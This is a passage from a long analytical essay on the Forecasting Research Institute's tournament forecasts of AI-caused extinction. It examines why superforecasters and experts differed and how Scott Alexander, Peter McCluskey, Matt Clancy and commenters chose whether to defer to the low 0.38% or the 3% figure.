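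Henshall told readers how short the superforecasters' track record was. Matthews mentioned only that it covered near-term events, without explaining why that might be a problem for a forecast about 2100. Neither mentioned that answers about very unlikely events can depend heavily on how the question is asked, as FRI had seen in its survey of the public.

The omission matters more for Vox, because TIME printed no extinction forecast from the superforecasters. Matthews reported that the sceptics had moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and a reader could easily take the second decimal place as a sign of precision.

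## Who told readers to trust the superforecasters, and on what grounds?

The bluntest advice came from Wash Park Prophet on 21 July 2023. "I trust superforecasters over domain experts," the blogger wrote, citing the superforecasters' better track record. The blogger named no studies and did not discuss how far into the future the forecasts in that record looked.

Matt Clancy, the researcher whose study Rodriguez raised with Karger, made a much longer case. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he asked whether faster scientific progress is worth having if it also hastens new biological weapons. The answer could depend on whose forecasts he used, because the yearly extinction risk he derived from the XPT experts' answers was 143 times the risk from the superforecasters'. Clancy wrote that he lacked the expertise to judge the participants' arguments, so he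 compared the two groups instead and put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about 3 in 4.

Clancy was writing about engineered pandemics and did not say which AI forecast to use. But his reasons mostly concern the people in each group, so they might also apply to AI. He cited the groups' track records, the experts' apparent pessimism, and the finding that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower forecasts themselves. Commenters made similar points about the AI figures, and one also complained about the reading material FRI gave participants.

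### Does a good record carry over to 2100?

The argument from track record takes the outside view, since it ignores what either group said about AI. It has three premises:

1. Superforecasters have predicted events better than specialists have.
2. The skill behind that record also works for AI extinction by 2100.
3. Specialists know nothing about AI that outweighs this skill.

Tetlock's research supports the first premise for politics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, describes subject experts in general as often poor forecasters in their own field. But it adds that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another, and the second premise depends on that transfer.

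The time horizon is a bigger problem. The superforecasters' record covers about two years, and the XPT's question about 2100 looked 78 years ahead. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that Tetlock himself had doubted whether longer-term forecasts would be useful. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a sceptical post that draws on Tetlock, calls forecasts beyond about five years almost useless for policy. It argues for a low estimate on other grounds, saying that any estimate of the risk from technology should start from a base rate of zero because humanity has never gone extinct. Tetlock's doubts remove a reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, but they don't favour the experts either.

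Clancy acknowledged that the evidence on long-range forecasting was scant, and cited two studies. Rhys (2023) asked academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes two to nine years after they began, a horizon several times longer than the superforecasters' usual one. The groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the true effect, which is a modest point in their favour.

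The other study, a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, is closer to the subject of catastrophe. Futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. When Clancy added up the probabilities, the low ends of the experts' ranges implied 1.23 attacks, the midpoints 2.75 and the high ends 5.4. There was apparently one attack, so the low ends were the most accurate.

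This is weak evidence. If attacks happen independently and the expected number is 2.75, there is still about a 24% chance of seeing one or none. A single attack is only about twice as likely under the low estimates as under the middle ones. Ackerman's study also included no superforecasters, so it can suggest that experts overestimate such dangers but not that superforecasters would have done better.

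A superforecaster's record is also weak evidence of skill with rare events. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If a certain kind of event happens 3% of the time, someone who always says 0.38% will on average score only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, worse than someone who always says 3%. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens the average score by 0.01, nearly 15 times as much. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record while being wrong by a factor of eight about unlikely events. One blog commenter, who had managed a superforecaster in Tetlock's earlier project, recalled that this person often gave realistic possibilities a probability of 0%.

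Some forecasters with strong records also disagree with the XPT's superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out after his 2023 prediction contest included Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and, more tentatively, Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that community ties could explain the pattern. Still, anyone who trusts the superforecasters because of their record has to explain why they give these forecasters' records less weight. Accuracy within the XPT doesn't settle whom to trust, since the Forecasting Research Institute found its superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

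### Does expertise in AI count for more?

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over the third premise. One pointed out that superforecasters beat the CIA despite its expertise in geopolitics. Another replied that expertise should matter more for AI. Most people pick up a passable understanding of world politics from the news, but until recently they could not learn about AI that way. Forecasters can also get a base rate for geopolitical events from fairly clear precedents, which advanced AI lacks. AI is a technical subject too, and the forecasts concern systems that nobody has built yet.

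A defender of the superforecasters answered that whether AI will cause human extinction is partly a geopolitical question, because a hostile AI would have to win some kind of struggle against humanity. The defender added that someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of wars or weapons.

This point is reasonable, but it fits the XPT's forecasts only loosely. Knowledge of weapons and logistics should matter most for predicting whether a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, but the groups differed more on whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. That depends on how AI systems behave and how governments respond, and neither group is expert in both.

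At least one superforecaster, who reported having a doctorate in machine learning, gave reasons for low estimates. This participant argued that new technology spreads slowly, and that personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics. The participant also argued that an AI would need people to maintain its power plants until it had machines that could do the work. Readers can weigh these arguments without relying on anyone's track record.

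### People who choose to study extinction

According to the selection argument, people who already expect a catastrophe are more likely to study one for a living or spend months debating it, so some of the experts' worry came before their expertise. The argument also depends on nothing similar having drawn unusually calm people into forecasting. If both claims are right, the experts' median is too high and the superforecasters' is the better guide.

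One blog commenter joked that existential-risk experts either entered the field because they thought a catastrophe was likely or now need the income, then admitted to not being quite that cynical. Clancy cited forecasts FRI had collected about catastrophes with natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have no obvious connection to AI. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave such a catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, while the least concerned third gave it 0.01%.

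Clancy took this as a sign that one group was biased, and he thought it more likely that the experts were too pessimistic. He could see why someone too pessimistic about catastrophes would study them, but not why someone too optimistic about them would enter forecasting contests and do well. He also argued that superforecasters find out when they have been too optimistic, while experts may never find out that they have been too pessimistic.

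The 14-fold difference is between the most worried and least worried participants, not between the experts and the superforecasters. According to Wash Park Prophet, the experts put the probability of a natural catastrophe at 0.09% and the superforecasters put it at 0.05%, so the experts' figure was less than twice as high. For an AI catastrophe, it was nearly six times as high. General pessimism may explain part of the experts' higher figure for AI, but most of the gap seems to be specific to AI.

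The point about feedback is also weaker for extinction than for ordinary events, because optimism about rare events barely worsens a forecaster's Brier score. And if the arguments for AI risk are good, people who understand them will worry and want to work on the problem. So we should expect a field full of worried people whether or not the worry is justified.

### Volunteers, dropouts and people who stayed away

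A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement applied the selection argument to the tournament itself, arguing that joining the XPT was a natural choice for superforecasters, who already forecast in their spare time, but an odd one for experts. The commenter thought the experts' higher dropout rate (51%, against 19% for superforecasters) supported this, because it suggested that many had second thoughts about taking part. Experts who joined anyway would tend to score high on openness, the personality trait that goes with unusual choices and beliefs, and open people may find arguments about extinction easier to accept.

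The commenter presented this as a guess and proposed ways to test it. FRI could give every participant a personality test. It could also recruit academics from unrelated fields who are as busy as the experts and ask them to forecast. The commenter expected those who agreed to take part to give high estimates too. That result would suggest that the experts' worry had more to do with who volunteers than with expertise.

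The dropout figures add little to the openness argument, which has to rest on who signed up. Since the published medians seem to include people who left, the 3% was not missing a calmer half of the experts. Participants also had ordinary reasons to leave. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates. Karger told Rodriguez that the experts had not had time to engage with every part of the process in as much detail as FRI would have liked.

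The commenter who called AI extinction partly geopolitical thought earlier surveys had a similar problem. Only 17% of the researchers invited to a 2022 survey of AI experts responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. This weakens Karger's reassurance that the XPT's expert figures resembled those in earlier research. If the same kind of person volunteers each time, the results will be similar even when they don't represent the field.

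Selection may also have raised the superforecasters' median, since three of them told Karger they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong. Three more forecasts near zero would have moved the median down by only one or two places in the ranking of 88 answers. The median would have changed much only if many more had stayed away for the same reason without saying so, and nobody knows how many did.

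### A list with 5% on it four times

The commenter who raised the survey problem also blamed FRI's background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The commenter doubted it was a coincidence that the experts finished near 5%, which appeared four times. The commenter thought the experts were reluctant to stray far from these estimates, while the superforecasters resisted them better and noticed that most came from effective altruist sources, which might share a bias.

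Anchoring can explain the gap only if the list influenced the experts much more than it influenced the superforecasters. Suppose each forecast is a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the 5% on the list. The median superforecaster finished at 0.38%, so the list had a weight of at most 7.6%, which would require the person's own estimate to be zero. If the median expert privately agreed with the superforecasters' 0.38% and the list raised the answer to 3%, its weight must have been about 57%. If the list shifts estimates by ratios instead, the limit for superforecasters disappears, but the experts' weight has to be about 80%.

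Anchoring that strong seems unlikely in people who had thought about the subject before, though a smaller effect is quite possible. The FRI employee who expected experts to be less susceptible than the public gave a similar reason, that most experts already had considered opinions.

A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% thought the list had instead held the higher forecasts down. It included Ord's 10%, and the participant believed that many people took this and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the "doomer" position and did not want to go above it. Both accounts could be true, since a list centred on 5% might raise the lowest answers and lower the highest. The effect on the median would depend on how many forecasts the list moved past it in each direction, and measuring that would require an experiment that hid the list from some participants.

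One participant recalled, without having checked, that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's approach and put in their own figures. Carlsmith broke the path to disaster into steps and multiplied their conditional probabilities. The participant speculated that people fail to imagine each step properly, so their estimates for each step drift towards 50%, which would make answers of around 5% common whatever the true risk. The arithmetic is plausible, since four steps at 50% give about 6% and five give about 3%.

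### Low, but still near the top of the list

Readers could accept the superforecasters' figures and still regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Wash Park Prophet sided with the superforecasters but wrote that AI "ranks high on the threat list" and called their forecasts for all causes combined "troublingly high". The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, and 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen. They ranked nuclear war above AI only as a cause of catastrophe.

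Clancy did not dismiss the experts' fears about pandemics either. He recommended reducing the risks of new technology as a separate goal alongside faster science, because he thought those risks were not negligible and the harm would be great if he was wrong. His odds of 3 to 1 also give the experts' forecasts considerable weight. Someone who applied the same odds to AI would add three quarters of the superforecasters' 0.38% to one quarter of the experts' 3% and get about 1%. That is nearly three times the superforecasters' figure, and more than 70% of it comes from the experts' forecast.

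## Why did Scott Alexander and some participants not defer to the low figure?

Peter McCluskey took part in the XPT as a superforecaster. He worried about AI more than most of his colleagues did, and months of debate did not persuade him otherwise. He described the experience in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (McCluskey, 2023), which Scott Alexander quoted at length in a July 2023 essay about the tournament on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander called McCluskey's account the strongest reason for relying on his own judgement, and his estimate of the risk of AI extinction stayed far above both groups' medians.

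### What McCluskey saw

McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only a small fraction of the participants and may not have come across the well-published AI researchers FRI had recruited. He expected the experts he met to be more accurate than pundits or politicians, though perhaps not by much. He also doubted that the tournament offered enough money or prestige to attract the very best experts.

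He also thought the debate had covered too much. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions out of 59 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about when AGI would become dangerous if its goals conflicted with people's, and how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought the discussion had mostly stopped producing anything new after a couple of weeks.

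Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype like the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They remembered technologies such as the internet, which had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey could see how 75 years of overpromising would give that impression to someone who followed AI through the news. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people thought this way, and he entered the tournament without a prepared answer.

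McCluskey's impression was that the most general AI system could replace about 10% of human cognition in 2022, up from less than 1% a decade earlier, but he admitted that he had failed to turn this into solid evidence. A reader of Alexander's essay explained why a sceptic might not accept it anyway. The reader suspected that most of the hours of thinking behind the Apollo missions went into calculation. Computers have since taken over nearly all of that work without becoming generally intelligent, and people have stopped regarding it as an important part of human thought. So a machine can take over a large share of today's mental work and still be far from AGI. The superforecasters who didn't believe McCluskey in 2022 may have underestimated AI, but he hadn't given them much reason to change their minds.

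McCluskey's main success was with a colleague who thought that how an AI could understand cause and effect was a great mystery. He pointed the colleague to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the colleague could then imagine the problem being solvable.

McCluskey's judgement was unusual on at least one question. He first put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control at 0.01%. After someone suggested that an alien invasion would count, he began to worry that an alien police force within about ten light years might be watching and might grow nervous about humanity's ability to settle other star systems. He raised his forecast to 2%, about 500 times the median of either group. He could be right, but he evidently gives speculative arguments more weight than most participants did, so readers should be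 more careful about accepting his claim that the other side's arguments on AI were poor.

### What other participants remembered

Other participants described their experiences in comments on Alexander's essay and on the Effective Altruism Forum, and some were harsher than McCluskey. One said they were not a superforecaster but believed FRI had counted them as one. Only about a third of this person's group joined the discussion, and one member insisted that humanity could not die out unless God ended the world. Another participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. In one group, participation fell so sharply after the first round that many questions had answers from only two or three people.

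The expert group had similar problems. A software engineer applied after reading about the tournament on Alexander's blog. They expected to be rejected and didn't understand why FRI would class them as a specialist in long-run risks to humanity. A biology expert went along with everyone else's forecasts on the AI questions because they had little to contribute. FRI's AI-expert medians exclude biologists, so this didn't directly affect the 3% figure, but it shows that some of the apparent agreement within teams came from people copying others' forecasts.

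One participant agreed with McCluskey that the format was too shallow for a disagreement as deep as the one about AI. But while McCluskey thought the sceptics were ignorant of AI, this participant thought most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with critics such as the AI researcher Quintin Pope. Both may have been right about the people they met, since each had seen only part of the tournament.

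Some participants remembered the tournament more favourably. One said that several teammates had written detailed, well-supported rationales and that most of the others had made an acceptable effort. The team had discussed AI a lot and had Ord's estimate and others to consider, but few people changed their minds. Another participant thought the best discussions came in the later stages, which people who left early would have missed. An expert who commented on McCluskey's post remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by pointing out considerations they had overlooked and correcting misreadings of the questions. McCluskey wrote on the funding site Manifund that one fellow participant was more competent and diligent than most superforecasters.

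People with complaints may be more likely to post comments, so we can't tell from these stories how common the problems were. The stories also give little reason to think that 0.38% is too low, because a few absurd answers barely move the median of 88 forecasts and careless people can err in either direction. Hadshar's imperfect comparison suggests that the figure is, if anything, too high, since the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower forecasts than the rest.

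In his interview with Rodriguez, Karger replied to complaints of shallow debate by saying that critics can make them about any such study. That is a good answer to a general complaint, but McCluskey had specifically wanted fewer questions, more attention to the main cruxes and better experts. FRI's follow-up study went a long way towards meeting those demands, yet the sceptics barely changed their views. So although the faults McCluskey found in the tournament were probably real, they don't seem to be the main reason the two sides failed to agree.

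### Alexander looks for a reason to dismiss the result

Alexander had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He admitted the tournament's results were awkward for him, because both groups' forecasts were far below his estimate and those of people he trusted, such as Ord.

Alexander thought bad incentives did little to explain the low forecasts, even though nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of humanity. Most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuading people and predicting their answers, and the tournament otherwise asked people with good records for their honest opinions. He also doubted that anyone would choose between 0.4% and 3% to protect their reputation, because humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show which forecast was better. The arithmetic supports this, since survival has a probability of 99.62% on the superforecasters'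 figure and 97% on the experts', and so would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

However, people with so little to lose from a bad answer also have little reason to work hard. McCluskey also thought that rewarding participants for matching each other's answers could discourage them from using evidence that is hard to put into words. He could not tell whether this had made the forecasts better or worse.

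Alexander then asked whether the forecasters were bad at the task, and used pandemics as a check. He estimated from history that a natural plague of the kind FRI asked about has about a 25% chance of occurring per century, or 20% by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, which he thought reasonable because medicine has improved. The two groups also gave similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed mainly about things that had never happened, including engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI.

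This was enough for Alexander to reject incompetence as an explanation. But one of his readers pointed out that a sensible answer about pandemics shows only that a forecaster can use a historical record. AI extinction has no such record, so the check can't show which group to believe about it.

Alexander took more seriously a third explanation, that the participants may have known too little about the arguments. McCluskey's account suggested to him that many had barely encountered the case for AI extinction before, and he thought some of the AI experts might have specialized in something like robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a clever person to absorb the subject. He was not impressed by the objections McCluskey had reported, that AI was all hype or would never understand causality.

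One reader replied that the arguments for AI extinction, unlike quantum physics, involve no long proofs or difficult experimental results, and that the participants understood them and found them implausible. The belief that AI was hype cannot fully explain the low forecasts either, since the forecasts stayed low even when FRI told participants to assume AGI by 2070.

### Had events overtaken the forecasts?

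The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time Alexander wrote, GPT-4 had come out, and reports of its training cost already suggested that the superforecasters had forecast too little AI spending. He therefore asked whether people in 2023 understood AI so much better that they could ignore forecasts from 2022.

He used Metaculus to estimate how much the superforecasters might have changed their minds since then. Its forecasters had answered similar questions about global catastrophe in the summer of 2022 and had kept updating. If the XPT's superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the same factors, the results would be:

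| Catastrophe | Metaculus, summer 2022 | Metaculus, July 2023 | Factor | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | After the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 30% | 38% | 1.27 | 9% | 11% |
| From AI | 6% | 15% | 2.5 | 2.13% | about 5% |

The 5% is a forecast of catastrophe, not extinction. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by the same 2.5 gives 0.95%, less than a third of the AI experts' pre-ChatGPT figure. So even if Alexander's adjustment is right, it closes less than half of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts and leaves the superforecasters far below his own estimate.

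The method also assumes that the superforecasters' estimate would have risen by the same factor as Metaculus's, 2.5. Metaculus's rise was also 9 percentage points, and adding 9 points to the superforecasters' 2.13% would give 11%. Multiplying is more sensible, because the same evidence should move a person who starts at 2% by fewer points than a person who starts at 6%. But it still assumes that both groups would have found the news equally surprising and equally worrying.

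Alexander thought events since 2022 could justify only a small increase in the forecast risk of extinction. He thought the main news was that AGI might come sooner, but most participants already expected it by 2100 and disagreed about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. He could see that less time to prepare might make AGI more dangerous, but he would have been surprised if people who put extinction at 0.4% were reasoning that way. FRI had also gone back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, and they mostly kept their forecasts.

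The software engineer who had taken part reacted to the same news in the opposite way, lowering their forecast of AI extinction from the 3% they gave in 2022 to between 2% and 2.5%. ChatGPT's abilities came as a shock, but they also suggested to the engineer that an AI could be very capable without having goals of its own. One person's reaction proves little about the others, but it shows why we can't assume that impressive progress in AI would have raised everyone's estimate of the danger.

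Alexander also tried to find where he and the superforecasters disagreed. He split the path to extinction into three steps, in which human-level AI (AGI) arrives, wants to kill everyone, and succeeds. Judging by eye, he thought the superforecasters gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and he guessed that they gave superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, about a 50% chance if AGI came. He thought these estimates could explain their lower forecast for catastrophe even if they were no more hopeful than he was about making AI safe. But the estimates could not explain their low forecast for extinction, so he concluded that they must also think AI is more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone.

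Alexander had taken some of these numbers from Metaculus because FRI had not asked about superintelligence. A commenter objected that Metaculus used a weak definition, which covered AI that merely matched human abilities. The commenter thought superforecasters would find reasons to expect little change in normal life even if AI met that definition. The superforecasters gave very fast economic growth a low probability, which offers some support for this view.

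### Two theories of updating

Alexander failed to explain the result away, so he asked whether he had to change his estimate because so many well-qualified people disagreed with him. He described two theories of how to change it.

A person taking the inside view considers everything relevant, including the fact that experts disagree, and reports the probability that still seems right. Alexander jokingly described this as consulting a mysterious lobe of his brain. If he thinks about the XPT and the danger still feels like 33%, then 33% is his estimate.

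On the outside view, Alexander reasons, he should defer to the experts. He wishes that other people who reject expert opinion, such as those who believe the Moon landings were fake, would trust the experts over their own reasoning, and it would be hypocritical to exempt himself whenever he felt sure.

Alexander saw two possible compromises. He could think hard about the outside view and see whether his own estimate changed. Or he could generally act on the experts' view while keeping his private estimate separate, so that other people would not count the same opinion twice. If he announced 3% only because the XPT's experts had said it, a reader might mistake his figure and theirs for two independent estimates that agreed.

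Alexander lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, and said this was as low as he could get himself to go. The midpoint, 22.5%, is what someone would get by giving the XPT about a third of the weight and his original estimate the other two thirds. Using the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% makes little difference to this average, because both are so far below 33%. By Bayes' rule, moving to 22.5% treats the whole tournament as evidence only 1.7 times as likely if humanity will survive AI as if it won't. That is a small response to a result he had said seemed trustworthy, though one reader thought the size of the change matched what had worked for them in prediction contests.

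The comparison with people who deny the Moon landings exaggerates how much Alexander had to concede. The landings left physical evidence, and experts can show why the denials are wrong. A pilot, another example from the discussion, has landed many planes and would know about any failure. A reader suggested considering people's expertise, the difficulty of the task and their record before deferring to them. By those tests, the XPT's forecasters deserve much less deference on AI extinction than pilots do on landing a plane. But Alexander's 33% does not necessarily deserve more trust than their numbers, because he had no record on the question either.

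### Is it fair to discount people whose arguments seem bad?

Alexander said he felt tempted to change his estimate when he imagined experts applying their expertise to the problem. He was less tempted once he heard their reasoning, which sounded to him like "the same dumb arguments" he had dismissed elsewhere.

This argument has some merit, because people defer to experts on the assumption that they have good reasons, and learning that the reasons are bad removes some of the grounds for deferring. One of Alexander's readers gave a good example from the start of the Covid pandemic. Health officials in the reader's country claimed that the virus killed about 0.01% of the people it infected, when 0.4% of the whole population of Bergamo in Italy had already died of it. Even if everyone in Bergamo had caught the virus, the true rate there had to be at least 0.4%. Anyone could check this without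 knowing virology, and accept it without already being worried about Covid.

Alexander found the XPT's arguments weak, but whether "it might be hype" was a weak argument in 2022 depended largely on how far one expected AI to progress, which was part of what the two sides disagreed about. Another reader replied that the case for AI extinction sounded to them like "dumb arguments". If people may ignore anyone whose arguments seem bad to them, Alexander and this reader can both keep their opinions, but so can the Moon-landing deniers Alexander worried about.

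He was also judging the arguments second-hand. McCluskey had heard a fraction of the debate, and Alexander had taken the examples he found unimpressive from McCluskey's account. The colleague with doubts about causality then turned up in the comments on Alexander's essay and gave a much fuller case. He had since taken part in FRI's follow-up study. He listed about a dozen things that would have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity, including:

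- the development of AI that is far better than people at almost everything
- cheap and capable robots
- enough infrastructure around the world for AI to operate wherever people live
- governments and armed forces giving up control
- a failure to notice the danger or stop it in time

He said that the difference between a 30% risk and a 1% risk could come down to whether a person gave each step a 90% or a 70% chance. His arithmetic is about right, since twelve steps at 90% give 28% and twelve at 70% give 1.4%. This helps explain how two reasonable people could end up so far apart without either finding the other's estimate for any single step absurd.

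A weakness of the argument is that its answer depends on how many separate steps a person lists. If an AI were capable enough to build its own robots and infrastructure, several of the steps would be nearly certain. With only six uncertain steps at 70% each, the risk would be 12%. The colleague acknowledged that some people would see later steps as nearly certain once earlier ones had happened, though he did not agree. Still, "AI won't understand causality" was a poor summary of his case. Another commenter added that even the original doubt was not foolish. Pearl's methods can estimate the size of an effect once someone has assumed which things cause which, but getting a machine to learn that structure from raw data remained unsolved.

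Karger and colleagues suggested that participants looked for evidence to confirm their beliefs, which is another reason for caution. People can easily do this without noticing when they judge an argument by how convincing it seems. Alexander's reaction to McCluskey's account fits this pattern, but so does a sceptic's reaction to Alexander.

A fairer test would compare people who understood the subject, and in these discussions the informed participants disagreed. The superforecaster with a doctorate in machine learning argued that the risk was low, while McCluskey thought the low forecasts came partly from ignorance. Alexander could reasonably have given the tournament less weight because many participants knew little about AI. But to expect a higher number for that reason, he also needed evidence that better-informed people gave higher numbers, and one superforecaster's testimony was weak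 evidence of that.

Alexander ended by joking that he was following the experts' example, since the experts and superforecasters had also refused to adopt each other's estimates. But the AI experts' median estimate for extinction had halved during the tournament, and Alexander lowered his own estimate by about a third.

### Nobody's number

Alexander deferred to neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts. His estimate of 20–25% was about 60 times the superforecasters' 0.38% and seven or eight times the experts' 3%. He thought the tournament could justify a figure of at most 5%, or perhaps 10% after recent events, but his own estimate was still higher.

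Two others who rejected the low figure did not recommend 3% either, but proposed relying on the judgement of different people. McCluskey doubted that the experts knew much that he didn't, and suggested that many of the changes of mind during the tournament were "the blind leading the blind". He was more impressed that leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had become more worried since it ended. A commenter on LessWrong thought that the people best able to predict AI progress mostly worked at leading laboratories and could not share what they knew. The commenter believed readers would learn more by inferring those people's beliefs from what they said and did than from another tournament.

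This may be a better choice of experts, but someone who chooses experts after hearing their opinions can find support for almost any estimate. Hinton and Bengio are well known partly because they voiced alarm, while other distinguished researchers did not voice alarm.

A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the superforecasters' view more bluntly, calling their "1% chance of AI extinction" ludicrous and unfit to be the basis for decisions. The 1% figure was their forecast for extinction from all causes, and their forecast for extinction from AI was even lower. The mistake did not affect the commenter's argument that the superforecasters had reached the wrong answer, whether or not their methods were reasonable. Alexander did not go as far as this commenter, who relied on the inside view and gave no weight to anyone else's opinion.

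In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded FRI a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the XPT, saying that it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. The award did not commit the foundation to either group's forecast.

No AI-risk researcher seems to have told readers to adopt the experts' 3%. The nearest thing to an endorsement came from a superforecaster in the tournament who also put the risk at about 3%. This participant stressed how hard it would be to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, given how many live in deserts, rainforests and remote islands, and thought that 3% already allowed for methods of killing that nobody had yet imagined. Few people had a reason to defend the experts' number, because those who found it too high could cite the superforecasters instead, and those much more worried than the experts thought it understated the danger.

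### Alexander's answer to the second study

FRI's follow-up tested Alexander's suggestion that the participants had spent too little time on the arguments. The sceptics had far more time to consider AI in the second study, and their forecast barely changed.

Alexander responded in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) that he had already lowered his estimate after the first study and would not keep lowering it every time another came out. His estimate was now 20%, the bottom of his earlier range. His main reason for not being at 100% was that AI systems might begin to seek power only gradually, which would give people several chances to learn how to control them. The sceptics were calm for quite different reasons, as they expected AI to be slow to acquire the last human abilities and thought that people might choose not to use it.

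Alexander was right not to treat the sceptics' forecast as new evidence about what superforecasters believe, because FRI had picked them for the very low numbers they gave in the first tournament. But the study weakened a suggestion he had used to justify giving the XPT less weight, that superforecasters gave low numbers because they had not spent enough time on the arguments. He therefore had reason to take the original 0.38% more seriously, though perhaps only a little, given how FRI had picked the sceptics.

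Alexander did consider possible reasons to dismiss the low figure. He thought the two sides had understood each other, and he tentatively accepted that the study had chosen good experts. The sceptics also didn't seem to have underestimated the speed of current research, because both groups had fairly similar expectations for the next decade. Yet he wrote that the experiment was perhaps "not a resounding success". A commenter took this to mean that Alexander would have called it a success only if the superforecasters had moved towards his view. The criticism is a little unfair, since the study was meant to explain a disagreement and found no near-term question that could settle much of it. But there is a real danger that people will keep looking for faults in a study until its result no longer surprises them.

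Alexander's better argument in 2024 was that superforecasters do not all agree. He knew of at least ten who were very concerned about AI, including members of Samotsvety, and thought there were probably many more. He noted that Samotsvety had performed at about the 98th percentile in his own forecasting contest. He wondered whether good forecasters normally split into two camps, and whether taking the median of everyone usually works when they do. If most cluster near zero and a minority near 25%, the median will reflect only the larger camp's view. Adding a few members to either camp would hardly change the median unless the camps were nearly equal in size, in which case it could jump.

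He also asked whether forecasting is a single skill that works on any subject or a talent for predicting near-term political events. He suggested, half-jokingly, checking whether religious superforecasters believe in the Day of Judgement. If some do and others don't, superforecasters already disagree completely about a major event in humanity's future, and their skill has not resolved the disagreement.

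## Who said that neither figure should be relied on?

Alexander and McCluskey rejected the superforecasters' figure because they thought the danger was greater. Other readers doubted that anyone could meaningfully estimate the probability of AI extinction, so they rejected both groups' figures. Some of their best evidence came from FRI's survey of the public, in which the same people gave very different answers when FRI changed the way it asked.

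### What the public said when FRI asked twice

FRI surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. It asked for percentages, and the median respondent gave 2% for AI extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both answers fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez that he wondered at first whether the tournament had taught FRI anything, since it could have asked random people on the internet instead.

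FRI then showed the same people a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time FRI asked for odds, so respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

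The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower in the odds version than in the percentage version. In expected deaths among today's eight billion people, it fell from 160 million to about 270. But AI's share of the total hardly changed, from two fifths of the median for all causes in the percentage version to half in the odds version. The respondents may have had a fairly steady view of how AI compared with other dangers but very little idea how to put a number on it.

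Between the versions, FRI switched from percentages to odds and added the list of events. The respondents were also answering for a second time. The survey can't separate these effects, and readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about which mattered most. One blamed the switch to odds, saying that people usually see percentages in forecasts of things like elections and odds for lotteries, so 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high. Another expected the rare events on the list to have a bigger effect, and suggested giving some people the rare events as percentages and others a list of common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

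Some people chose the lowest probability left on FRI's shortened list, which suggests that the list affected the answers. Karger thought they may have had a poor sense of small probabilities, or may have chosen the lowest option to say that the risk was very low. If they meant only that, their answers are little evidence of whether they believed 1 in 30 million or 1 in 30,000. But Karger mentioned only "several" such people, who may not be enough to explain the whole drop.

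The percentage version wasn't necessarily better. Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she said less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning as a comparison, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger didn't know whether such comparisons help on average. He and his collaborator Pavel Atanasov were testing different ways of asking, and results from the first few hundred people suggested that some of them produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events.

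### Is the experts' 3% a product of the question format?

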